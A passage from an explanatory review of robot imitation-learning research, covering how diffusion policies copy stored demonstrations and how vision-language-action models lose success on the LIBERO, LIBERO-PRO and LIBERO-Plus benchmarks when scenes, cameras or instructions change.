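| Diffusion policy | 100% | 5 | 2.65 s |
| Lookup table | 100% | 5 (2 reported as unfamiliar) | 0.009 s |
| Pixel comparison | 63.3% | 6 | 0.09 s |

The lookup table matched the diffusion policy's success on familiar grasps and was almost 300 times faster. The comparison of paths is stronger evidence for premise 1 than equal success, because two systems can succeed equally often without working in the same way.

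The results for altered scenes measure how often a policy chose the right stored sequence, not how often it picked up the cup. In familiar scenes, the pixel comparison always chose the right sequence but completed fewer than two thirds of the grasps. The lookup table's results also depend on its similarity threshold. With a stricter threshold, it reported all seven altered scenes as unfamiliar.

The experiment covered one task, with a single demonstration for each cup position. He and colleagues are unsure whether the results would hold with more data, and their small simulation suggests the copying might not persist. A large network trained on 20 points from the outline of a star reproduced only those points, while one trained on 100,000 learned the whole outline, much as Pham found with points on a circle.

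Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, found the same change in an artificial control task. Each observation had 16 numbers, only one of which mattered, and an action was correct if it fell in any of four separate ranges. With 1,000 training pairs, each from a different observation, the policy mostly copied the stored action and ignored the other three ranges. With 100,000 pairs, it used all four and copying almost disappeared. Copying therefore seems to come from sparse data rather than from diffusion policies as such, though a real robot's images vary in many more ways, so preventing copying there may require far more data.

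A policy that copies stored actions can still vary its response to an observation if its stored cases include alternatives. Chew Chia and colleagues recorded several expert actions for the same observation in a simulated truck-unloading task. In one example with four possible grasps, the resulting policy used three of them over ten attempts, whereas a policy with standard training used the same one all ten times.

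### Moving objects in a standard test

Larger robot policies, called *vision-language-action models*, also take a written instruction. Developers usually build them from models already trained on images and text, then train them on robot demonstrations. Many test them on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The best models succeed more than 90% of the time, but the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in tiny changes to where the objects start.

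In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes and tested three models, with 50 attempts per task. The models were OpenVLA, which is open, and π0 and its successor π0.5, which come from the company Physical Intelligence. The table shows the lowest and highest average success among the four groups of tasks.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–99% | 82–98% | 93–98% |
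| Object's colour, texture or size | 81–98% | 79–95% | 92–98% |
| Instruction reworded | 96–98% | 82–97% | 93–97% |
| Different surroundings | 0–98% | 27–60% | 46–73% |
| Objects moved | 0% | 0% | 8–38% |
| Different target or action | 0% | 0% | 0–1% |

A few of these averages do not match the individual results behind them (OpenVLA's 81% should be about 91%), but the errors are too small to affect the overall pattern.

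When objects were moved, π0.5 succeeded in at least 88% of attempts on seven of the 40 tasks and in none on 25 others, a split that the averages hide. It could evidently reach some of the new positions reliably, so a general loss of precision does not explain its failures.

Zhou and colleagues also show examples in which a model made nearly the same movements even when they relocated the target object, removed it or replaced the instruction with meaningless letters. This resembles the replaying that He and colleagues found. The model responded too little to a change, like the language model that gave the stock answer about steel and feathers.

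### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, several of them OpenVLA variants, on seven kinds of change. The models' original success rates ranged from 76.5% to 97.6%. The table shows how far these rates fell, in percentage points.

| Change | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 62 | 19 to 91 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 | 45 to 88 |
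| Blur, fog and other image noise | 40 | 10 to 70 |
| Object layout | 30 | 15 to 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 to 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 to 50 |
| Background | 23 | 3 to 65 |

The losses from a new starting pose help explain why errors compound. A robot that has drifted off course is also in a pose that no demonstration contains, and every model performed badly from such poses.

Some of the camera changes were large, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, or 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. A person would still recognise the objects, but an object at the same place in the picture may need a different arm movement. People steering a robot arm by camera would probably also need time to adjust, though the study did not test people. The task may therefore have become harder, which would explain part of the loss in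 performance.

A camera on the robot's wrist helped OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeed more often after the outside camera moved. The success rate was 59.7% with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so its view of a nearby object stays much the same when the outside camera shifts. Adding a wrist camera is another way to make the right cases look similar, which premise 3 says the system fails to do.

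The results for object layout combine two changes, adding unfamiliar objects and moving the target. Adding objects did little harm to half of the models, but moving the target caused a large drop in performance. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually was rather than what it was.

They also conclude that almost all the models ignore their instructions. The best evidence is that when the instruction named a different target, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the robots usually went for the original object and success fell nearly to zero. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one.

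However, the same model did much worse on long tasks without an instruction, so it must sometimes use the words. Rewording the instructions also hurt performance, which would not have happened if the models ignored the words completely. Performance fell much more here than in LIBERO-PRO, which used simple changes such as "grab" for "pick up". In one instruction, Fei and colleagues changed "plate" to a "flat surface used for holding food", which many people would also need a moment to understand.

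### More varied demonstrations

The models' failures may reflect the data more than the models. If the soup is always in the same place during training, "pick up the soup" and "move the arm to this spot" fit the demonstrations equally well. The model can then use position as a shortcut, just as an image classifier can use the background to recognise a cow.

Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful episodes with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, image noise, instruction wording and extra objects. Overall success on the altered tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. On tasks with changed camera angles, it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the training and test angles differed by only about 5 degrees, so the test cases were close to the training ones.

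With new starting poses, success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The extra episodes replayed the original actions in altered scenes, with the arm's starting pose and the target's position unchanged. The model could learn from them to ignore a new camera angle or background, but they contained no new movements.

A very small amount of new data is sometimes enough to adapt a model to a new viewpoint. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one-shot adaptation to adjust only how a model processes images. Training 4.7 million parameters gave a higher average success rate on LIBERO from new viewpoints than a version of π0.5 with 467 million retrained parameters. If changing the visual processing is enough to restore success, the model must still have had the right movements but failed to select them, which fits premise 3 better than premise 4.

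Scores on LIBERO-Plus drop less on altered tasks for models from 2026 than for earlier models. In the 2025 tests, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% on the original tasks and 69.6% on the altered ones. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 scored 96.75% and 80.03% respectively, without extra training for the altered tasks.

*ΔWAM* (2026) reports success rates of 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% on the altered ones. The latter is 2.1 points higher than π0.5's score, which was therefore about 86%, compared with 53.6% for π0 in Fei and colleagues' test. Broader training data may explain much of π0.5's improvement over π0, but the two models also differ in design. Unlike several of its competitors, the ΔWAM model had no large-scale robot pretraining, so such pretraining is not the only way to reduce the drop in success on altered tasks. The model succeeded 96.2% of the time from new starting poses,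 but new viewpoints and large rearrangements remained difficult.

π0.5 scores about 86% on LIBERO-Plus but at most 38% on LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects. The LIBERO-Plus score is an average over many kinds of change, including several that lower scores only slightly. All of these LIBERO results come from simulation, so the losses on real robots could be larger or smaller.

Real robots also benefit from variety. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes policies trained on demonstrations from up to 32 environments, for tasks such as pouring water and arranging a computer mouse. Policies trained in more environments did better in new ones. When there were few objects and few environments, adding objects helped more than adding environments. The gains followed a power law, in which each doubling of variety removes about the same fraction of the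 remaining shortfall. For example, if one doubling reduced the shortfall from 40 points to 28, the next would reduce it to about 20.
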